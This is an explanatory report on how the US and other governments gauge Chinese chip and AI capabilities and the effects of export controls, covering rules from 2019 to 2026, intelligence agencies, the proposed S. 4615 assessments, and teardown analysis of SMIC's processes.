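# How governments assess foreign AI and chip capabilities and the effect of export controls

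## Chips, AI models and export controls: what has to be known

An export control is a legal rule that bars the transfer of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, buyers or uses, or requires a licence for it. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its export controls to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and since November 2026 it has also limited what Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a large part of the reason. Developers need many advanced chips to train an AI model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its weights) until it performs well on a huge body of data. They also need chips to run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. The computing power available for either job is usually called compute.

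Governments that impose export controls have to find out what the other country can do: which chips its factories can make, how many foreign chips it holds or rents, and what models its developers build with them. They also have to find out how much of this the controls have changed. A country's capability may be well hidden, but somebody in a factory or a data centre knows it. The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which no spy or satellite can observe. A strong Chinese chip therefore does not prove that the controls failed, nor does a weak one prove that they worked, although people often treat them as proof in public debate.

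The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that American sales of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures alone don't show how much of the decline was due to export controls. The first broad controls on such equipment date from October 2022, when three quarters of that year had already passed, and the figures leave out American equipment that reached China through third countries. Even with a complete count of deliveries, an analyst estimating the effect of the controls would need to know whether Chinese factories bought Japanese, Dutch or Chinese machines instead, and how much they had stockpiled beforehand.

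Policy can depend directly on the factual question. On 29 November 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

### From design to data centre

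An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models require, mostly vast numbers of multiplications and additions done at the same time. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for video games) are the best known. AMD sells a competing line, and Huawei sells its Ascend chips in China. Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of that software. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and pay other companies to manufacture their designs.

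Chip manufacturing depends above all on lithography. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. Older machines, made by ASML and by Nikon and Canon of Japan, use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. A factory without EUV machines can still make fine features with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. This technique, called multi-patterning, adds steps, each of which adds cost and can introduce errors.

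Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch material away and measure the result. This cycle repeats for months until the circuit is complete. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of these machines. Very few companies can run the whole process at the most advanced level. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, with Samsung and Intel some way behind. China's largest contract manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

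Every estimate of chip output uses three manufacturing terms. A process node is the label for a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "7 nm". A smaller number means denser transistors, but it no longer matches any measurable length on the chip. A die is a rectangular piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that becomes a chip or part of one. The yield is the share of dies or finished chips that work. Accelerator dies are very large, so perhaps sixty fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, and if thirty of them work, the yield is 50 per cent. Larger dies tend to have lower yields because one defect can ruin a whole die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

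A working die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a usable accelerator. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data; without them it cannot run at full speed. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor in one unit, and TSMC is again the central supplier. Packaging can also make up for some weakness at earlier steps, because a company can combine several chips from an older node into one more powerful unit. The Congressional Research Service points out that this is a possible way around the controls. The last stage is the data centre, where thousands of accelerators share networks, power and cooling. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep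 up with demand, so the shortage is not limited to China.

Any of these steps can limit how much compute a country gets, so high capacity at one step may say little about the total. Tao cites SMIC's reported monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers at the end of September 2026, up from about 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many AI accelerators could be made, because it combines old and new nodes and is counted in eight-inch equivalents, which are smaller than the wafers used for advanced chips today. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst whom Tao interviewed, still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck for China.

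### The controls, 2019 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, first targeted individual companies. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a licence. Huawei could still have chips of its own design made abroad, so in May 2020 BIS expanded its "foreign direct product rule", which applies American controls to goods made outside the United States. The expanded rule covered any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced chip factory, including TSMC's, contains American tools. Restrictions on named companies are easy to avoid, however. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government.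 BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed partnerships with American suppliers.

In October 2022 BIS shifted its focus from companies to technology, requiring licences to export advanced chips and certain chipmaking equipment to anywhere in China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by basing its controls on a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) and performance density. TPP is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, and performance density relates TPP to the area of silicon. Nvidia then offered China the H20, a modified H100 with much less computing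 power but fast memory, which suits it to inference.

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls further up the supply chain. It restricted exports of HBM and advanced packaging equipment to all of China, applied the foreign direct product rule to more chips and chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It left ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's work on HBM, off the list. The Congressional Research Service noted that the company could still buy American equipment as of September 2025.

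American controls on equipment would achieve little if Dutch and Japanese firms sold the same machines, so the Biden administration negotiated with both governments to bring their rules into line with its own. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, began to require licences for the company's more advanced DUV machines that September and widened the requirement a year later. Neither country's rules name China, and they still differ from the American rules in scope and licensing practice.

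US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS told Nvidia in the spring that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, then in August approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. By then the Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about the chip. BIS also began requiring licences for chip-design software, but lifted the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

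President Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, still marked the shipments "approved, not shipped" on 11 May, and that the number of chips that reached China was unclear. One analyst attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised the imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion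 worth of the chips in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, but by then it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred from export to China.

All these rules governed where a chip went, so they did not cover remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent access in Malaysia to chips it could not buy at home. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. Its stated aim was to bring protections on remote computing closer to those on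 physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that networked data centres count as one if they share their resources as a unified whole. An H200 rates at about 15,800 TPP, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than the 150,000 chips in the licences for Tencent alone. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying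 American-owned customers, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. China's Ministry of Commerce objected immediately.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which addressed the kind of gap that Huawei's many related firms exploit. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

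### Sources of intelligence, and a difficult target

Governments have four main ways of learning what another country would rather not disclose. Human sources are people with access, such as engineers or officials, who pass on what they know. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, such as calls, messages and data traffic. Imagery, mostly from satellites, shows buildings, power lines and construction work. Open-source intelligence comes from material that is public or for sale, such as company accounts, customs records, patents, job advertisements and research papers. The US intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse foreign intelligence, uses all four.

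These methods were developed largely for assessing armies and weapons, and they work less well on commercial technology. Unlike a missile silo, an accelerator is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The same chips can serve a shopping app in the morning and a weapons laboratory in the afternoon, and the building would look the same in a satellite photograph. Chinese policy makes assessment harder by blurring the line between military and civilian organisations, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting even the Chinese buyers to whom it granted licences.

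China's capabilities also change quickly, so a finding about what it could buy or build in one year may be of little use in the next. Nvidia had the A800 and H800 ready soon after the October 2022 rule. A factory can raise its yield without any change visible from outside, and a developer can get more out of the same chips by writing better software.

Private companies hold most of the facts that matter. Yields, customer lists and the size of a training run are trade secrets, and companies have commercial reasons to disclose some things and hold back others. Firms still publish a good deal, sometimes more than a weapons programme would. DeepSeek has released the weights of its V4-Pro model, and Tao notes that open-source software already supports the model on several Huawei Ascend systems. Any government can download the model and test how good it is. But an analyst can't tell from the weights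 alone how many chips DeepSeek used to train it, who owned them, or which country they were in.

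## Which agencies do the work and who sets their questions

BIS is outside the intelligence community, so it cannot order satellite photographs or phone intercepts itself. A BIS official who wanted to know whose chips DeepSeek had trained on would have to ask an intelligence agency. Analysts there would first search the information they already had. If that did not answer the question, they would request new collection, and the request would compete with many others for the time of agents, listening stations and satellites.

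A ranking called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework largely settles that competition. The president approves the priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) manages the list after asking departments what they need. A question about Chinese chips has a better chance if the White House has already ranked the subject high. Commerce can therefore gain as much by persuading the National Security Council staff, who coordinate policy for the president, that the subject matters as by writing a better request.

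### The American agencies

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the US intelligence community and its budget but runs no spies or satellites. Tulsi Gabbard held the post in March 2026, and Jay Clayton held it by August. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts who each cover a region or a subject, works under the DNI. It brings the agencies together and writes assessments on behalf of the whole community. A broad question, such as whether China could do without foreign accelerators by 2030, would normally go to the council.

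Narrower questions go to particular agencies. The CIA recruits human sources and employs analysts who combine every kind of evidence; in 2021 it set up one mission centre for China and another that covers technology. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets imagery, while the National Reconnaissance Office runs the spy satellites and buys most of the commercial pictures. Chip factories and data centres are natural subjects for such pictures because they are large, fixed and visible from above. Dividing the work between the two agencies causes problems. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Reconnaissance Office's purchases do not match the imagery agency's stated needs well, and the committee has long worried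 about low spending on commercial images.

The Energy Department's intelligence office, which is part of the U.S. intelligence community, draws on scientists at the national laboratories. These laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their staff can work out what a foreign cluster could do from its chip type and power supply, which few career intelligence analysts could do.

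BIS has its own evidence, including licence applications, export filings and the results of end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that an item's location and use match what the buyer declared. Intelligence analysts need this material as much as BIS needs theirs, but BIS has no power to direct intelligence collection. The Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, is better placed because it has an office that is part of the intelligence community.

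Intelligence has a limited role in licensing decisions. Under a 1995 executive order, Commerce refers licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee chaired by Commerce, of which the CIA is a non-voting member. CIA officers can, for example, warn the committee that a buyer has ties to a Chinese weapons programme, but they cannot block the sale.

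Keeping BIS separate has some merit, because officials who wrote a control have an interest in believing that it works, and analysts in another agency are freer to report that it does not. But BIS staff, who know the rules best and know which facts would change them, may never see the raw reporting. They also need security clearances and secure rooms to read the finished reports. Even then, BIS may be unable to cite a classified report when it adds a company to the Entity List and the company demands to know why.

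### What the community states in public

The community's main public product is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires by law. The National Intelligence Council coordinates it among all the agencies. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators she was presenting the community's assessment, not her personal views.

In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and judged that China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. It said China is using a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread the use of AI at home and abroad. The agencies also wrote that the most advanced AI research depends on advanced semiconductors, which let developers train the largest models at speeds and scales that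 would otherwise be impossible. Because only a few regions can make such chips, both Washington and Beijing treat domestic production as a priority.

According to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, US intelligence agencies had already judged in their 2025 assessment that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. AI was more prominent in the 2026 edition. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described it as a major subtheme, increasingly treated as a strategic matter as well as a technical one.

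A BIS official would find little to use in the assessment's AI section. It contains no estimate of Chinese chip output, count of smuggled accelerators or judgement on whether American controls have slowed China. This is partly because of secrecy, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in classified settings. But the agencies do comment publicly on export controls elsewhere in the same document, listing them with underfunding, poor quality control and sanctions as burdens on Russia's space industry.

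### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of tasks for federal agencies. One task is to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. The plan assigns it jointly to the intelligence community, the Energy Department, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Under the plan, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are also to keep comparing how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

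The second task is for Commerce to lead a new effort to "collaborate with IC [intelligence community] officials on global chip export control enforcement". Officials are to watch for countries or regions through which buyers may be diverting chips. They can then increase end-use checks where the risk is high, especially where BIS has no export control officer.

The most visible result came from CAISI, which published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But testing a model that anyone can download requires the least secrecy of any part of the work. Intelligence on unreleased models and diversion routes would be classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of it agencies have collected or passed on. The plan also left the agencies to work out the arrangements among themselves, with no deadline for either task and no duty to report to Congress.

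### The Senate's bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee tried to require a written account of the full consequences of a sale before it goes ahead. In its August 2026 report, the committee wrote that it was "unaware of any formal mechanism" for giving the president and Congress a full account of the security risks while an important export still awaits a decision. Agencies already advise on licences, and a law from fiscal 2023 provides for the intelligence community and Commerce to collaborate against foreign commercial threats, but the committee's point was that nobody has to produce such an account.

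Section 709 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would require the Director of National Intelligence, acting through the National Intelligence Council, to deliver a written assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licensed exports of AI technology or the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The bill's definition of AI technology covers American model weights, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and computers on Commerce's control list. Each assessment would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

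It would have to address ten subjects, and many of them concern the risk that the recipient country passes the technology on:

- the country's own export controls on AI technology
- its past, present and expected dealings with China, Russia and other countries of concern
- actual or suspected transfers to those countries
- what further leakage would do to American efforts to keep its advantage
- how quickly American agencies and companies could detect a leak
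- what the recipient could do to reduce the danger
- how the intelligence community would check compliance with a licence
- whether the export would reinforce American dominance in AI
- the intended and likely uses, including military, intelligence and surveillance uses
- current and planned agreements between the two governments

Most of these are ordinary intelligence questions. Whether a sale would reinforce American dominance is closer to a policy judgement, and chip companies and their critics disagree about it. The committee left that question out of the shorter list of six subjects in its report.

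Congress has a model for this in nuclear trade, where the president must send it a proliferation assessment with any proposed agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. But the United States signs few such agreements, while Commerce handles a steady flow of licences. Section 709 also sets no minimum size for an export, so one replacement machine for a factory in an allied country could require the same ten-part assessment as a hundred thousand accelerators. The 1995 order gives officials 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Unless officials paused that period, they could meet the deadline only if the National Intelligence Council finished its assessment on the day the application arrived.

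The assessment would go to the president and the congressional intelligence committees. Section 709 does not require the DNI to send a copy to the Commerce Secretary, who grants the licence, or require the Secretary to refuse a sale that analysts consider dangerous. The pressure on a Secretary who approved such a sale would come from knowing that Congress had the analysts' warning.

Under Section 606 of the bill, the DNI would seek an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce to open an Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office in the department's headquarters by 1 January 2028. The office's duties would extend beyond counterintelligence, which is protection against foreign spies. Its director, an intelligence officer serving for three years, would make sure that the Secretary's requests for critical intelligence were sent and promptly answered. The director would also find ways for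 Commerce's specialists, even those without clearances, to share their knowledge with the intelligence agencies. The bill would allow spending on secure video and communications up to top secret level. Another section would clarify that the DNI can share intelligence with federal agencies outside the intelligence community.

Neither section had become law by 8 December 2026. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, and in early September LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) still listed the written report of 5 August as the latest action. Intelligence bills often pass as part of the annual defence bill, as the previous year's did, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the new defence bill. The U.S. House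 of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), prepared the same day, includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. That act may not include section 709, because the House had its own version of the intelligence bill. When the House Intelligence Committee passed that version in July, its published highlights included more money for AI tools and a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, but did not mention an assessment before export licences.

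### A new centre, or better use of the old ones

In 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, admitted that technological and economic targets had received too little attention. Proposals to fix this already existed, but DeepSeek's success that year strengthened the case for them. In 2020 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a national centre for analysing foreign science and technology from open sources. Since 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has argued for a national centre for techno-economic intelligence. It would bring together people who follow foreign companies, investment, supply chains and laboratories, so that they could answer a question about chips without first assembling a team from several agencies.

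A new centre would be hard to staff because few people understand both chip manufacturing and intelligence work, and it would have to take many of them from the CIA, the Energy Department's laboratories and BIS. It would also add another office that has to agree to an assessment. The centre would not automatically get more satellite time, which would still be allocated under the priorities framework.

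The US government has also been closing such offices. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would cut the DNI's staff by more than 40 per cent and absorb or close several specialised centres. S. 4615 would abolish the intelligence community's Innovation Unit and its chief data officer, among other bodies. But it would also create a task force of no more than 25 staff, for five years, to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Its members would agree on warning signs and coordinate how the agencies collect intelligence on them. A similar task force for chips would bring much of the benefit of a centre at a lower cost, provided its leaders had enough authority over collection.

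The government's contact with companies also matters because they hold so many of the facts. The committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about foreign spying. It directed counterintelligence officials and the FBI to exchange information with developers, including about foreign attempts to copy a model's abilities through its normal service.

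### Other governments

In Britain the Department for Business and Trade decides on export licences through its Export Control Joint Unit, with advice from the defence and foreign ministries. The Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office, uses all sources to write assessments for ministers, and the AI Security Institute, in the science ministry, tests advanced models. Britain therefore has the same separation between licensing and intelligence collection. It has also had a similar problem with priorities. In its 2023 report on China, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called the resources devoted to the Chinese threat "completely inadequate".

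The Netherlands has a much smaller intelligence system but is home to ASML, whose engineers know the company's machines and customers. The foreign ministry handles export licences and can draw on the civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, which have long worked together against weapons proliferation. The AIVD named China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security in its annual report for 2022. Dutch officials are well placed to know what ASML has sold to a Chinese factory. It is harder for them to find out what the factory then does with the machine, and American intelligence may help them with this.

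Taiwan, South Korea and Japan assess foreign capabilities largely by investigating who is trying to take their technology. These investigations can reveal a good deal about China's weaknesses, because a company that recruits engineers for a particular process step probably needs help with it. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, part of the justice ministry, said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegally poaching talent. It accused SMIC of using a Samoan company as cover for an office in Taiwan. The economics ministry, which runs export controls, added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers that June.

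South Korea's National Intelligence Service has a centre for protecting industrial secrets, while the trade ministry supervises exports of designated "national core technologies", including memory chips. In Japan, the economy ministry issues export licences and publishes a list of foreign organisations of concern, and the Public Security Intelligence Agency warns companies about attempts to obtain their technology. These arrangements suit governments whose companies are the targets of such attempts, but are less suited to estimating China's total compute, which depends on evidence from far beyond any one country's firms.

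The European Union writes common rules on dual-use exports but leaves licensing to its member states. Its intelligence analysts in Brussels have no spies of their own and depend mainly on what national services choose to share. In October 2023 the European Commission asked member states to jointly assess the risks in four technologies, including advanced semiconductors and AI. The quality of these assessments depends heavily on a few countries, since most members have no company like ASML and no intelligence service that follows Chinese chip factories closely.

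China built its system to find out what others have made so that Chinese engineers can make it too, whereas American analysts mostly study what China can already make. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956 and now under the science ministry, collects and analyses foreign research for the country's planners and laboratories. It is the centre of a network with counterparts in provinces, ministries and the defence industry. Much of their work is lawful and routine. They read journals, patents, standards and conference papers, and pass the useful parts to Chinese engineers. Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who wrote a Chinese textbook on defence science intelligence in 1991, estimated that open sources could meet about 80 per cent of the need. Secret collection, by the Ministry of State Security and others, could then concentrate on the rest.

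## How analysts find out what a foreign chip factory can make

Foreign analysts, like China's own information institutes, can learn a lot from things that anyone can buy or read. A finished chip is the best evidence of how small a factory can make a chip's features, because analysts can measure them directly. Records of machine purchases help analysts estimate how many wafers the factory could process. Analysts depend largely on people who have been inside the facilities to learn the yield, which neither source reveals, and to assess machines that have not yet made a chip.

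### Taking a chip apart

In a teardown, a laboratory buys a phone or an accelerator card and takes out the processor. It then grinds away or dissolves the package, the casing that protects the die and connects it to the circuit board. Technicians photograph the bare die and mark out its blocks, such as processor cores and memory.

The size of a block is a first clue to the manufacturing process. One type of core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip takes up about 22 per cent less area than in the previous chip, though its design hardly changed. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, attribute most of the reduction to SMIC's move from the N+2 version of its 7 nm technology to the next version, N+3.

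The technicians next cut thin slices through the die and put them under an electron microscope. In a modern transistor, current runs through thin upright fins of silicon, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. Technicians measure the pitch, which is the distance from one fin, gate or wire to the next. They also measure the height of the standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers repeat in rows across the chip. Cell height and gate pitch largely determine how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner calculate this density from two common circuits, giving a simple logic gate a weight of 60 per cent and a larger circuit that stores one bit a weight of 40 per cent. They compared N+3 with N6, a TSMC process of the same class:

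| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the finest metal wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

Finally, the laboratory matches the measurements to a known process. Engineers at different factories solve the same problems differently, so their combination of choices is often recognisable. SMIC, for instance, fits three of the lowest vertical wires to every two gates in both N+2 and N+3, while TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate. Before anyone had opened the Kirin 9030, observers guessed that it was a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 chip, and SMIC had published nothing that settled it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from the Canadian company that has long dominated the teardown business, identified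 a new process that was still well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

Deciding which node a process belongs to takes some judgement, because different measurements can suggest different nodes. In 2022 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip with a process it classed as 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the gate and wire pitches matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that the fins were even further apart. An analyst who looked only at pitches would have put SMIC a generation further back. But Jones accepted the 7 nm label because the cells were as short as those in TSMC's 7 nm process and the density, 89 million transistors per square millimetre, was close to that of the first 7 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

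The measurements are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their fin dimensions come from a handful of cuts. One slice seemed to show a strange new type of logic cell until chemical analysis revealed that they had cut into a neighboring block of memory. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also sells teardowns, and the article promotes the firm's new laboratory. But its competitor TechInsights agrees on which process made the chip, which is reassuring.

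Transistor density is also a poor guide to performance. Huawei's fastest phone core, made on N+3, drew 4.5 watts in tests, while a low-power Apple core did 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. Analysts also cannot tell with a microscope how many dies the factory threw away for each good one, what each cost or how many it made.

A teardown also comes late, because analysts must wait until the chip is made and sold. SMIC had been producing 7 nm chips since July 2021, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. TechInsights' finding came about a year later. The company first identified the Kirin 9030 quickly, in December 2025, but its full report on the chip's structure, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis*, followed only in March 2026. Phone chips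 are easier to obtain because shops sell phones by the million. Accelerators go mostly to data centres, so a laboratory may wait much longer for one.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerator

In 2024 TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and sanded down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The processor was an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's best AI accelerator. Earlier reports had named SMIC as its manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the die, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020.

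The TSMC die that TechInsights found in a Huawei card mattered because the chip was the later Ascend 910B. TSMC had legally made the original 910, which Huawei sold on an earlier version of the same card, and Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the ban, so TSMC silicon alone would not have been suspicious. Nobody could tell from the die how Huawei had obtained it. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had contacted the Commerce Department about the matter. Huawei said it had made nothing through TSMC since the rules changed, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". TechInsights did not publish its measurements, and Bloomberg learned of them from people who knew about the report.

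The explanation came from government officials rather than from examining the chips under a microscope. They told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to place the orders, and that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such production to approved chip designers.

The discovery lowered estimates of what SMIC could make and raised estimates of how many accelerators Huawei could build. Until then, an analyst who saw Ascend 910Bs in Chinese servers would probably have assumed that SMIC made the dies and concluded that it could make large, difficult dies in quantity. Once TSMC was known to be a source, the same servers were much weaker evidence of that. The finding also fitted the doubts that American officials had already expressed about SMIC's ability to make 7 nm chips at scale. But Huawei's existing stock of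 accelerators was no smaller than before, and the reported two million dies meant that it could keep building them for some time even if SMIC's production went badly.

One card could not show that TSMC had made every 910B, and CSIS's sources say SMIC also made them, with a yield of about 20 per cent. A second teardown strengthened the point about the stockpile. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910B's successor, the Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies. According to Notebookcheck, that chip also contained TSMC dies. So a newer and faster Huawei accelerator was not, by itself, a sign that SMIC had improved.

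The finding also came very late. Bloomberg cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had spotted the 910B in server products as early as 2022, so for perhaps two years, anyone using the chip to judge SMIC's abilities was partly judging TSMC's.

### Printing finer lines with older machines

SMIC's achievement is reaching these densities with only the older DUV lithography machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart in one exposure, but the finest wires on the Kirin 9030 are 32.5 nm apart.

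Chipmakers can make lines closer together than a lithography machine can print them by using a form of multi-patterning. The machine prints temporary lines, and another machine coats them with a thin film. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of every line. Technicians then dissolve the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film where each one stood, at half the original spacing. Repeating the procedure on the walls halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints temporary lines 128 nm apart and uses this procedure twice to get fins 32 nm apart.

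Doubling the number of lines once reduces their spacing from 80 nm to 40 nm, and doubling it again reduces the spacing to 20 nm. Jones noted in 2022 that 20 nm would be fine enough even for a 3 nm process, so there is no single node at which older machines stop working. But the method produces only parallel lines. The factory needs additional exposures to cut them into a circuit, and each exposure must line up with the layers beneath to within a few nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner think the next version of SMIC's process could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, though more layers would need two doublings and there would be less room for error.

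Each extra step reduces the yield, and the losses compound. If 99.5 per cent of dies survive each additional step, about 82 per cent survive forty of them. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, written after the launch of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, said the yield could be as low as 15 per cent with three or four passes through the DUV machine. The additional passes also take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed set of machines processes fewer wafers.

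### Counting the machines

An analyst who knows what equipment a factory has can work out the most it could produce. For each type of machine, the limit is

*wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ passes per wafer*

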